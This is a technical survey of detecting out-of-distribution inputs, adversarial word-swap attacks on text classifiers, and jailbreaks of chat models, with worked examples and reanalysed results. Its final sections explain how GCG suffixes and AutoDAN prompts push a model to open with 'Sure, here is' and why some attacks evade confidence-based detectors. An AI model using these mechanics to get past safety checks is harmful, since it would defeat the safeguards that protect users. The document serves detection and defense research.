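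Relative MD raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues also used BERT to recognize requests that a virtual assistant doesn't support. With BERT's original hidden states, relative MD raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After they fine-tuned BERT on the assistant's own categories, MD and relative MD both scored 0.98. Relative MD was therefore most useful for a general-purpose model, whose hidden states contain a lot of information irrelevant to the task.

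Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted the method to a model trained to summarize BBC news articles. They averaged the hidden states over each article's tokens. Because a model that writes text has no classes, they fitted one Gaussian to BBC articles, and they fitted the background Gaussian to C4, a large collection of English web pages. A positive score means that an input is closer to the general web than to BBC news. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the AUROC was 0.65 with plain MD and 0.83 with relative MD. On transcripts of casual dialogue, which are much less like news, both AUROCs exceeded 0.99.

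In their translation test, relative MD had an AUROC of 0.39 on legal texts, worse than guessing, for a model that translates English into French. These texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did. The researchers had labeled them OOD because they came from a different source, but text from a different source can still be close to the training data.

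### The choice of reference set

For a fine-tuned classifier, the reference set is easy to find. Wang and colleagues, who argued that attacked texts lie further from the training data, measured MD from the labeled examples used to fine-tune each classifier. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used the training set of their guardrail, a separate model that screens prompts, to compute one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. These reference sets cover only part of the training data, because the underlying language models had already learned from a much larger body of text.

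Developers of chat models usually keep their training data secret. Even if they published it, distance from it would be a weak signal, because the data is so vast and varied that few prompts would be far from all of it. Researchers therefore measure distance from a sample of benign prompts instead, and their choice of sample determines which prompts count as normal.

The two-coordinate example shows how much the distance depends on this choice. Suppose the second coordinate mainly reflects a prompt's language and the reference prompts are all in English. Adding prompts in Welsh and Tamil might raise its variance from 0.25 to 4. If the mean stays where it was, the MD of the point (0, 2) falls from 4 to 1, although neither the prompt nor the model has changed. An operator with an English-only reference set could therefore flag Welsh speakers' prompts because of their language. A reference set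 taken from real traffic can cause the opposite error, because it may contain undetected jailbreaks that make similar attacks look normal.

The sample also has to be large. For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If it is estimated from 4,096 prompts or fewer, it has no inverse, so MD can't be computed without simplifying the matrix or shortening the vectors. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 articles for their summarization model and 100,000 sentence pairs for translation.

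### KL divergence

KL divergence can compare a model's output with any distribution, not only the uniform one. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Suppose that a chat model complies with the prompts in a reference set 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. For a new prompt, it gives each a probability of 50%. Let p be the distribution for the new prompt and q the one for the reference set. With natural logarithms,

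KL(p‖q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511,

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368.

The two directions differ because they average the log ratio with different weights. KL(p‖q) is especially large when an outcome is likely under the new prompt but rare in the reference set, and it is infinite if that outcome has zero probability under q. Adding the two directions gives a symmetric measure, often called the Jeffreys divergence, which is 0.879 here. Another symmetric measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares p and q with their average and is always finite.

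A single prompt has no distribution of its own, so the claim that a jailbreak has a high KL divergence from the training data is incomplete unless it specifies which two distributions are being compared. A detector could compare the model's output probabilities for the prompt with its average output probabilities for benign prompts, as in the example. It could also compare two models' output probabilities for the same prompt. A researcher could estimate the distribution of words or hidden states in a large group of jailbreaks and compare it with that of a benign group. This can show that the groups differ, but it doesn't score individual prompts.

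A prompt can be treated as a distribution that gives all its probability to one text, x. The sum in the KL divergence then has a single term, and the divergence from a language model's distribution q reduces to −log q(x). This measures how improbable the text is under q, and perplexity is the same measure adjusted for length.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with T tokens is

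PPL = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)].

If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4. On average, the tokens were as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A fourth token with a probability of 1/10,000 would raise the perplexity to about 28.

Perplexity depends on how the model splits text into tokens. If another model gave the same text the same total probability of 1/64 but divided it into six tokens, the perplexity would be 2. Perplexities from models with different vocabularies are therefore not directly comparable, and neither are thresholds based on them.

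The average inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the text's cross-entropy under the model. For texts drawn from a distribution p and scored by a model q, the expected cross-entropy is

H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the model, so training a model to give its data a higher likelihood amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the data and the model, as *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) explains. But this describes the average over data from p and doesn't determine what likelihood the model will give to data from other distributions.

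### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models, which assign a likelihood to any input, can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to their training data. They trained the models on one set of images and tested them on another. The results for one model, Glow, are in bits per dimension, an average negative log-likelihood like the one used to compute perplexity. Lower values mean more likely images.

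| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | House numbers: 2.39 |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.96 | Handwritten digits: 1.83 |

Two other types of model gave the same result, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't help. But a model trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than house numbers.

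Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the house numbers having about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but varying less around them. The house numbers therefore sit in the middle of the training distribution, where the density is high. Reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood for the same reason, and an image of a single uniform color scored just 0.59. Similarly, a prompt that repeats one word hundreds of times can have a very low perplexity.

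Ren and colleagues found a similar problem with a summarization model trained on BBC articles. Its summaries often had lower perplexity for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles than for BBC ones, giving an AUROC of 0.42. The model often summarized an unfamiliar article as "All images are copyrighted". A model can assign high probability to a stock sentence like this even when the sentence has nothing to do with the article.

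Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest one of several proposed remedies in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, which is to flag inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there are far more sequences with around 90 heads, so seeing it is a good reason to suspect a different coin.

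Their test compares an input's negative log-likelihood with the average for the training data and flags a large gap in either direction. It can work on a single input or a batch. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but the results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of generative model. It also can't detect an unfamiliar input whose likelihood is close to the training average.

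*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the failures to background statistics, such as the blank area around a digit, and corrects for them by dividing the main model's likelihood by that of a second model of the background. Relative MD is based on this idea. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out the drawback that both models have to capture the background equally well. It instead corrects the likelihood for the input's complexity, which requires no second model.

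*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains why a model can give simple images a high density yet never generate them. The probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density, and simple images occupy a region with few dimensions and hence a tiny volume. Combining the likelihood with an estimate of the local number of dimensions worked much better than using the likelihood alone. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still describes the raw likelihood as unreliable for detecting OOD inputs.

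For text, the usefulness of likelihood depends on how the inputs differ from the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared language-model likelihood with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood was consistently better at detecting changes in the text's background and worse at detecting changes in its meaning. Both methods generally failed on challenge datasets, which researchers write to expose a model's weaknesses. Of the three kinds of input, these are probably the closest to an attack.

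### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model of the training data wouldn't solve these problems. A density measures probability per unit of volume, so it changes when new coordinates stretch or compress the space, even if they preserve all the information.

Suppose that some quantity x lies between 0 and 1 and has a density of exactly 2x. One could record the same data as x² or x³ without losing anything:

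| Recorded as | Density where x = 0.1 | Density where x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| x² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x³ | 6.67 | 0.74 |

A detector that flags low densities would rate 0.1 as more unusual than 0.9 in the first case and 0.9 as more unusual in the third. In the second case, it could not distinguish the two values. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some change of coordinates can give every point any desired density. The typicality test has the same weakness because it also relies on densities.

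MD is affected as well. Stretching or rotating the hidden states doesn't change it if one recomputes the mean and covariance, but a nonlinear transformation does. Each layer of a language model transforms the previous layer's output nonlinearly, so which of two prompts has the larger MD can change from one layer to the next.

The proof doesn't apply directly to perplexity, because texts are discrete and have probabilities rather than densities. But Le Lan and Dinh note that choices such as how to tokenize a text are similarly arbitrary and also affect the result. They argue that the problem remains even when the coordinates come from a useful learned representation, such as a model's hidden states. A representation containing only relevant information can still be transformed to give any ranking, so its suitability is an assumption that needs support.

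A more constructive reply is to use the ratio of two densities, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. The ratio is also closer to what detection requires. Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that the probability that an input is OOD depends on p(x | OOD)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine.

They illustrate the point with in-distribution data that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and OOD data with a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the in-distribution data has an AUROC of 0.86 because it flags values far from 0 in either direction, including negative values that are very unlikely to be OOD. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below zero is a better detector, with an AUROC of 0.92, because it flags the highest values first, which is the right rule here.

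To use a ratio, however, one has to specify what unusual inputs look like. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Similarly, a detector that used garbled suffixes as its examples of jailbreaks might miss a jailbreak written in fluent English.

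## Attacks on text classifiers and the decision boundary

Most attacks on text classifiers stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the classifier unsure. TextFooler and similar attacks change a text one word at a time and check the classifier's answer after each change. The finished text is therefore just past the decision boundary, which is where the two most likely labels are equally probable. With only two labels, each has a probability of 0.5 at the boundary, so the MSP of the finished text is usually not far above 0.5.

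Suppose an attacker wants a sentiment classifier to mislabel the restaurant review "The soup was cold, the waiter was rude and we left hungry." The attacker replaces one word at a time with a near-synonym.

| Change | "Negative" | "Positive" | Logit gap | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| "rude" to "brusque" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| "cold" to "cool" | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
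| "hungry" to "peckish" | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.2 | 0.56 |

The logit gap is the logit of "negative" minus that of "positive". The first two swaps lower the classifier's confidence without changing the label. The third flips the label, and the attack ends with an MSP of 0.56. If two further swaps each lowered the gap by another 1.2, the probability of "positive" would rise to 0.81 and then 0.93, and the classifier would be as confident as it is on many unaltered reviews. But an attacker who only wants the wrong label has no reason to continue, and every extra swap risks changing the review's meaning.

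The size of the last word swap limits how confident the classifier can end up in the wrong label. Before that swap, the right label still has the higher logit. If the swap changes the gap between the two labels' logits by *s*, the wrong label ends up ahead by less than *s*, and the MSP is below 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This limit is 0.77 for *s* = 1.2 and 0.98 for *s* = 4. Each word in a long review usually matters little, but a single swap in an eight-word sentence could move the classifier from near-certainty in one label to near-certainty in the other. Low confidence is therefore probably a less reliable sign of attack in short texts.

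With more than two labels, the MSP at the decision boundary can be even lower. The two leading labels still have equal probability there, so neither can exceed 0.5, and with four labels both can be as low as 0.25.

Researchers noticed the effect in images first. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, noted that an attack that stops changing an image at a probability of about 50% is often easy to spot, because classifiers are usually more confident than that about ordinary images. They added that an attacker can avoid this by altering the image more. Later, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MSP detection performance on images varies substantially across datasets and attacks.

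### Attacks that continue past the boundary

If the stopping rule causes the low confidence, a different stopping rule should remove much of it. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ADDMU* by continuing attacks on BERT until the wrong label had a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 on one dataset. They call the results far-boundary examples. In one case, the classifier was 93% confident about the topic of a headline on a video game awards show. An ordinary attack that changed one word left it 57% confident in a wrong topic, while a far-boundary attack that also changed one word left it 90% confident.

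The table shows how well the MSP detected TextFooler's attacks, with the threshold set so that it also flagged 10% of ordinary texts.

| Dataset | Detection rate, ordinary attack | Detection rate, far-boundary | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of sentences from film reviews) | 64% | 31% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| AG News (topic of news stories) | 95% | 82% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
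| Yelp (sentiment of restaurant reviews) | 74% | 66% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| SNLI (logical relation between two sentences) | 57% | 27% | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Yin and colleagues ran four attacks on each dataset, and the detection rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. The stopping rule accounts for part of the signal. Text length seems to matter too, since the two datasets with the shortest texts, SNLI and SST-2, had the lowest detection rates for TextFooler. But length can't be the only factor, because attacks on AG News were easier to detect than attacks on Yelp, even though AG News stories are much shorter than Yelp reviews.

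The AUROC stayed high even though the new stopping points were chosen so that the classifier would be about as confident, on average, on attacked texts as on ordinary ones. A likely reason is that the search again stopped soon after crossing its confidence threshold. Attacked texts clustered just above 0.9 still rank below the many ordinary texts at 0.99 or higher, even if a few very uncertain ordinary texts bring the two averages together.

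This also means that the detection rates for far-boundary attacks depend on a very permissive threshold. Every far-boundary example on SST-2, AG News and Yelp had an MSP of at least 0.9, so the detector could catch them only by flagging texts that the classifier was at least 90% confident about.

The paper's abstract overstates the result by describing existing detectors as worse than random guessing on these examples. The two detectors behind that claim became much worse but still did better than chance. The claim is based on the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and it compares the detectors with an F1 of 0.5, which one gets by flagging half of all texts at random. But the detectors were allowed to flag at most 10% of ordinary texts, and random guessing under that limit has an F1 of 0.17. Against far-boundary TextFooler attacks on SST-2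 and Yelp, the two detectors had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.64 and AUROCs above 0.8.

### Detection rates for five attacks

Wang and colleagues measured confidence and distance for five existing attacks on BERT and on RoBERTa, a model with the same basic design. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and A2T replace whole words, while DeepWordBug and TextBugger mostly alter characters. The four datasets, each with two labels, were SST-2, CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), RTE (whether one text follows from another) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same).

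Wang and colleagues plotted the scores of original texts and of the versions BERT-Attack produced against BERT. Most originals in SST-2 and MRPC had an MSP above 0.9, and most attacked MRPC pairs fell below 0.6, as the decision-boundary explanation predicts. The attacked texts also tended to have a larger Mahalanobis distance, and the difference was clearer on SST-2 than on MRPC. These differences are the basis for their claim that such attacks are easy to detect.

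Their results make it possible to check this. For each attack they report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified texts that the attack flips. They also report a "non-detectable" success rate (NASR), the share that it flips without triggering the detector. The detection rate among successful attacks is therefore

1 − NASR/ASR.

TextFooler's ASR against BERT on SST-2 is 95.16%, and its NASR with MSP detection is 53.47%. Out of 100 sentences, TextFooler flips BERT's prediction on about 95, and about 53 of those get past the detector. MSP detection catches the other 42, or about 44% of the 95. The table gives the rates for all five attacks in percent, with MSP before the slash and MD after it.

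| Model and attack | SST-2 | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: TextFooler | 44 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 30 / 19 | 40 / 5 |
| BERT: BERT-Attack | 42 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 29 / 24 | 38 / 31 |
| BERT: A2T | 49 / 71 | 4 / 35 | 29 / 71 | 28 / 59 |
| BERT: TextBugger | 46 / 3 | 4 / 9 | 29 / 14 | 31 / 5 |
| BERT: DeepWordBug | 30 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 15 / 6 | 18 / 3 |
| RoBERTa: TextFooler | 23 / 2 | 3 / 5 | 28 / 6 | 63 / 0 |
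| RoBERTa: BERT-Attack | 24 / 3 | 6 / 7 | 28 / 8 | 64 / 0 |
| RoBERTa: A2T | 29 / 2 | 5 / 6 | 14 / 1 | 53 / 1 |
| RoBERTa: TextBugger | 28 / 1 | 7 / 10 | 20 / 7 | 61 / 0 |
| RoBERTa: DeepWordBug | 17 / 1 | 3 / 15 | 12 / 4 | 46 / 0 |

These attacks are hard to detect at the paper's thresholds. MSP catches more than half of the successful attacks in only 4 of the 40 combinations, and its median detection rate is 28%. MD catches fewer than 10% in 30 of the 40. Combining the two would not help much against TextFooler on SST-2, where together they could catch at most 47% of the attacks on BERT.

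The MSP does worst on CoLA, where it never catches more than 7%. One possible reason is that a word swap can change the correct answer in a grammar task. "The committee discussed the plan" is grammatical, but replacing "discussed" with its near-synonym "talked" makes it ungrammatical. A classifier is then right to change its label, and may do so confidently. Yin and colleagues found evidence of this problem in sentiment data when they asked people to label SST-2 sentences attacked with BAE, which takes its replacement words from a language model. The sentiment had changed in 60% of the examples that their own detector missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one sentence, the attack had replaced "bright" with "bad". Some apparent detection failures therefore occur because the attack changed the sentence's meaning.

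MD does well in one case, flagging about 71% of A2T's attacks on BERT on both SST-2 and RTE. It isn't clear why. A2T changes fewer words than TextFooler on SST-2 (11% compared with 18%), and its altered sentences stay closer in meaning to the originals according to an automatic measure, so one might expect a smaller distance. When A2T attacks RoBERTa, MD flags only 1% to 6% of the attacks. An operator couldn't rely on a result that depends so heavily on which of two similar models is under attack.

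Wang and colleagues also tested the altered texts on larger language models, which provides another rough check of the boundary explanation. Texts altered to fool BERT need not be near another model's boundary. TextFooler's altered texts still fooled Mistral-7B, an open language model, in about a quarter of cases on SST-2, RTE and MRPC. The MSP detected at most 1% of these successful attacks, compared with 30% to 44% on BERT. With Llama2-7B, the detection rates fell less, to 4%, 16% and 32%. On CoLA, detection rates were higher for both language models than for BERT. Most of these results fit the explanation, although a prompted language model's confidence may behave differently from a fine-tuned classifier's.

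### Why a clear shift can give few detections

The plots are compatible with the detection rates because the plots show where most texts lie, while the detection rates depend on the detector's threshold. If the detector can wrongly flag only a few ordinary texts, the most suspicious-looking ones determine that threshold.

Suppose that a classifier processes 1,000 ordinary texts and 1,000 attacked ones, with these results:

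| MSP | Ordinary texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 60 | 200 |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | 30 | 400 |
| Below 0.55 | 10 | 300 |

The two groups are well separated, with an AUROC of about 0.92 if ties within a band count as half. Flagging every text below 0.9 catches 90% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 10%. But an operator who can accept a false positive rate of only 1% has to flag texts below 0.55, which catches 30% of the attacks. The classifier is less confident on the other 70% than on most ordinary texts, but more confident than on the ten ordinary texts that determine the threshold.

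Wang and colleagues seem to have used a strict threshold of this kind, though their wording is unclear. They set it at the "99% False Positive Rate of the training data", which probably means that 99% of the training texts pass and 1% are falsely flagged. Read literally, the phrase means that 99% of ordinary training texts are flagged, but a detector that flagged nearly everything could hardly have missed 98% of TextFooler's attacks on CoLA, as theirs did. The false positive rate on new texts could be higher than 1%, because classifiers tend to be more confident about the examples they were trained on.

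On MRPC, the detector's MSP threshold must have been below 0.6, because most of BERT-Attack's altered pairs had an MSP below 0.6 and the detector caught only 38% of them. That leaves a narrow band above 0.5 in which to catch attacks. MD caught only 6% of BERT-Attack's texts on SST-2 and 31% on MRPC, even though the shift in MD was more visible on SST-2. A larger shift in the bulk of the texts therefore doesn't guarantee that more of them will be extreme enough to detect.

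The choice of threshold also helps explain why Yin and colleagues detected 64% of TextFooler's attacks on SST-2 using MSP, while Wang and colleagues detected 44%. Yin and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 10%.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between ranking and detection in three recent language models. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, they used the models to classify news stories into which an attacker had inserted text naming a false label. Low confidence separated the resulting wrong answers from normal answers with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, the detector missed 36% to 73% of the wrong answers caused by a plain inserted note. At a target of 10%, it missed 22% to 45%.

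Most normal answers had a probability near 1, so the threshold fell among the few that didn't. In one set of tests it was between 0.62 and 0.72, depending on the model, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.73 passed. The share of wrong answers missed also depended on which normal stories were used to set the threshold. For one model, Yao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 stories at random from a pool of 500 and set a new threshold each time. In 95% of these draws, the threshold missed between 24% and 64% of wrong answers, although the attacks stayed the same.

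The plain note involved no step-by-step search, so the stopping rule can't explain why these answers had low confidence. A plausible cause is that the story still supported the correct label while the inserted text supported another.

### Detectors built for attacked text

MD can perform poorly even when hidden states are useful for detecting attacks, because a plain Gaussian can fit them badly. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) found that the 768-coordinate hidden states of BERT and RoBERTa had a variance of about 10⁻¹² in some directions. Squared MD divides the squared deviation in each such direction by its variance, so a deviation of 0.001 would add a million to it. Outliers also pull the estimated mean toward them and distort the covariance.

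Their method, robust density estimation (RDE), deals with these problems in turn. It uses a nonlinear form of principal component analysis to reduce the hidden states to the 100 directions that capture the most variation. It then looks for the subset of slightly more than half the training examples whose covariance is most compact, and fits a Gaussian for each class to this subset alone. RDE flags a text as suspicious if it has a low density under the fitted model. It needs no attacked examples for training.

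Yoo and colleagues compared it with a plain Gaussian and with perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model. These are the detection rates for TextFooler's attacks on BERT at a false positive rate of 10%:

| Dataset | Median length in words | Perplexity | Plain Gaussian | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 161 | 49% | 86% | 97% |
| AG News | 44 | 76% | 78% | 96% |
| SST-2 | 16 | 32% | 33% | 66% |

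The better fit doubles the detection rate on SST-2, so plain MD's weakness comes at least partly from how it is estimated. However, Yoo and colleagues didn't compare RDE with the MSP. When Yin and colleagues did, RDE had little or no advantage, even though it carefully fits a model to the classifier's hidden states and the MSP is a single number from the classifier's output. Against TextFooler, the MSP detected 64% of attacks on SST-2 and RDE detected 63%. The rates were 95% and 96% on AG News, 74% and 72% on Yelp, and 57% and 46% on SNLI.

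Yin and colleagues suggest that methods like RDE, which fit a separate distribution to each class, may be approximating the softmax probabilities. This is plausible because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax. The attacks that RDE detected also mostly had a small difference between the top two probabilities. Against far-boundary TextFooler attacks, its detection rate fell from 63% to 32% on SST-2 and from 72% to 32% on Yelp. Yoo and colleagues had found a milder effect on IMDB reviews, where continuing an attack past the boundary lowered RDE's AUROC by 3 to 6 points. Detection by perplexity improved in both papers, probably because longer attacks replace more words, which leaves stranger text.

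RDE's results also vary between experiments. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that RDE detected 96% of TextFooler's attacks on Yelp reviews, using Yoo and colleagues' collection of attacked texts. Yin and colleagues, who generated their own attacked texts, found that it detected 72% for the same attack, kind of model and false positive rate.

Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, built two detectors from distances to individual neighbors, which avoids the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cluster. One of them uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance from a point. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the *k* nearest neighbors, in increasing order, the estimate is

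LID = −[(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹.

The LID is 1.4 for neighbors at distances of 1, 2 and 4, and 7.1 for neighbors at 3, 3.5 and 4. A high value means that the neighbors are all about equally far away, as expected for a point off to the side of the data. The detector computes the LID at each of BERT's 12 layers and feeds the 12 values to a simple classifier.

The other detector, MDRE, measures the distance from a text to the nearest training example with the same predicted label. An attack changes a text's predicted class, so the attacked text might be far from ordinary members of the new class. MDRE computes this distance from the hidden states of four language models and again combines the results with a simple classifier. The table shows the accuracy of both detectors on equal numbers of original and attacked texts, so guessing would give 50%. The phrase-level attack rewords a text by translating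 it into other languages and back.

| Dataset and attack | LID | MDRE |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, character-level | 91% | 92% |
| IMDB, word-level | 84% | 76% |
| IMDB, phrase-level | 91% | 95% |
| MultiNLI, character-level | 73% | 70% |
| MultiNLI, word-level | 58% | 63% |
| MultiNLI, phrase-level | 61% | 68% |

MultiNLI resembles SNLI, and its test texts came from different sources than its training texts, so even ordinary texts were somewhat out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues think this made the task harder. Both detectors were also trained on examples of the attack they were tested on, an advantage that MSP and MD lack. Accuracy also doesn't measure false alarms separately. A detector with 84% accuracy that makes both kinds of error at the same rate wrongly flags 16% of ordinary texts.

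Other detectors exploit closeness to the boundary by disturbing the text or the model and checking whether the output changes. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) re-tested three of them. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance that tends to flip labels, and raises an alarm if the label changes. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and looks for a drop in confidence. WDR deletes each word in turn and learns from the changes in the logits. Against a synonym-swapping attack called PWWS, all three had accuracies of 89% to 94% on AG News, but only 56% to 84% on two sets of short film reviews, where guessing would again give 50%.

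Yin and colleagues' own detector, ADDMU, measures uncertainty that a high MSP can hide. It runs the classifier repeatedly with some internal units randomly switched off and measures how much the probabilities vary. It also masks random words and measures how far confidence in the original answer falls. On SST-2, ADDMU detected 67% of TextFooler's ordinary attacks and 62% of the far-boundary ones, compared with 31% of the far-boundary ones for the MSP. The MSP alone therefore doesn't show whether a confident answer is fragile. ADDMU needs more than a hundred runs of the classifier for each text, and the researchers used some attacked examples to choose its settings.

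RTD-Guard needs much less computation. It uses a second model, trained to spot replaced words, to find the five most suspicious tokens in a text, then masks them and measures how much the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes. In one example, a classifier had labeled an attacked sports story as science and technology with a confidence of 0.63. With the suspicious words masked, it labeled the story as sports with a confidence of 0.98. Zhu and colleagues report detection rates of 96% to 100% at a false positive rate of 10%, for four word-level attacks on AG News, IMDB and Yelp. Checking 2,444 news stories took 35 seconds, compared with 9 for the classifier alone and 384 for WDR. But they didn't test it on SST-2, the dataset of short sentences on which RDE had performed worst.

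## Jailbreaks and the first words of the reply

When a chat model refuses a request, its reply usually opens with "Sorry" or "I can't". When it complies, the reply often opens with "Sure". The first token's probabilities are therefore a good indication of whether the model will comply, and they are available before the user sees any of the reply. If a jailbreak only just overcomes the training to refuse, the probabilities should be split between the two kinds of opening, much as a classifier's are split between classes when a word-swap attack stops at the decision boundary.

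### Why confidence might fall

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for the low first-token confidence they observed on some models:

- **Surviving refusal.** The jailbreak makes "Sure" the likeliest opening, but "Sorry" keeps a substantial probability.
- **Unfamiliar input.** Jailbreaks are OOD, and their odd wording and special characters disrupt the context from which the model predicts its first token.
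- **Distraction.** The attack text draws the model's attention away from the rest of the input, which makes its reply less stable.

They present these as preliminary findings and hypotheses, and their only experiment concerns distraction. They put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before prompts to Vicuna-7B and estimated how strongly the instruction influenced the first token of the reply. The instruction had less influence when the prompt was a jailbreak.

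This is weak evidence that distraction lowers confidence. The experiment used Vicuna-7B, on which several attacks raise first-token confidence, so the effect it tried to explain was often absent. The measure also depends on prompt length. It multiplies the instruction's share of the total influence by √((m + q)/m), where *m* and *q* are the numbers of tokens in the instruction and the prompt. If every token had the same influence, the result would be √(m/(m + q)), which for a six-token instruction is 0.48 with a 20-token question and 0.10 with a 600-token jailbreak. AutoDAN's jailbreaks run to hundreds of words, so they would seem to distract the model even if it treated every token alike.

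A surviving tendency to refuse and unfamiliar input also fit together poorly as explanations for low confidence. If a cipher jailbreak works because safety training never covered ciphers, the model may have little tendency to refuse that could compete with "Sure". Its confidence would then fall only if it also had trouble with the cipher itself.

### Why confidence might rise

Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the model very likely to begin its reply with a word like "Sure". GCG, the best-known method for finding adversarial suffixes, changes the suffix to make a target opening such as "Sure, here is" more probable. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, work out the effect on the logits when the target is one token. The attacker minimizes the loss −log p, where p is the target's probability. The derivative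 of this loss is negative (p − 1) with respect to the target's logit and positive (pₜ) with respect to the logit of any other token *t*. Reducing the loss therefore tends to raise the target's logit and lower all the others.

Candogan and colleagues use this argument to explain the lower logits they saw under attack. They note that it isn't a full proof, since an attacker changes the prompt and not the logits directly. But the same argument implies that a successful enough search pushes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) toward 1.

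Other jailbreaks dictate the opening of the reply. The AutoDAN example that Chen and colleagues print tells the model to start with "Sure, here is how to". Candogan and colleagues asked Vicuna-13B to begin its answers to harmless questions with "Sure, here is". It did so 96.5% of the time, and the share of these questions that their detector wrongly flagged fell from 11.8% to 0.5%.

The two tendencies can be combined in an invented example. Developers have trained a chat model not to reveal how a novel ends, and a user asks for the ending in three ways:

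| First token | Plain request | Jailbreak that barely works | Jailbreak that works easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| "Sorry" | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| All others together | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| MSP | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

As the attack grows stronger, the MSP falls and then rises again. If benign prompts to this model typically have an MSP of 0.85, a detector that flags low confidence catches a jailbreak that barely works but misses one that works easily. A search that stops at its first success may produce a jailbreak that barely works, which the detector would catch. A model with little safety training may comply easily, and the detector would then miss the attack.

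### Free Jailbreak Detection

Chen and colleagues built a detector on first-token confidence and called it Free Jailbreak Detection, because it adds almost no computation. It has four steps:

1. Put a short instruction in front of the user's prompt.
2. Compute the logits for the first token of the reply and divide them by a temperature.
3. Apply the softmax and take the largest probability.
4. Flag the prompt if this probability is below a threshold, and otherwise let the model finish the reply.

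The finished reply goes to the user, so the model doesn't have to run twice. Processing a set of benign prompts took 396 seconds with the detector and 394 without it.

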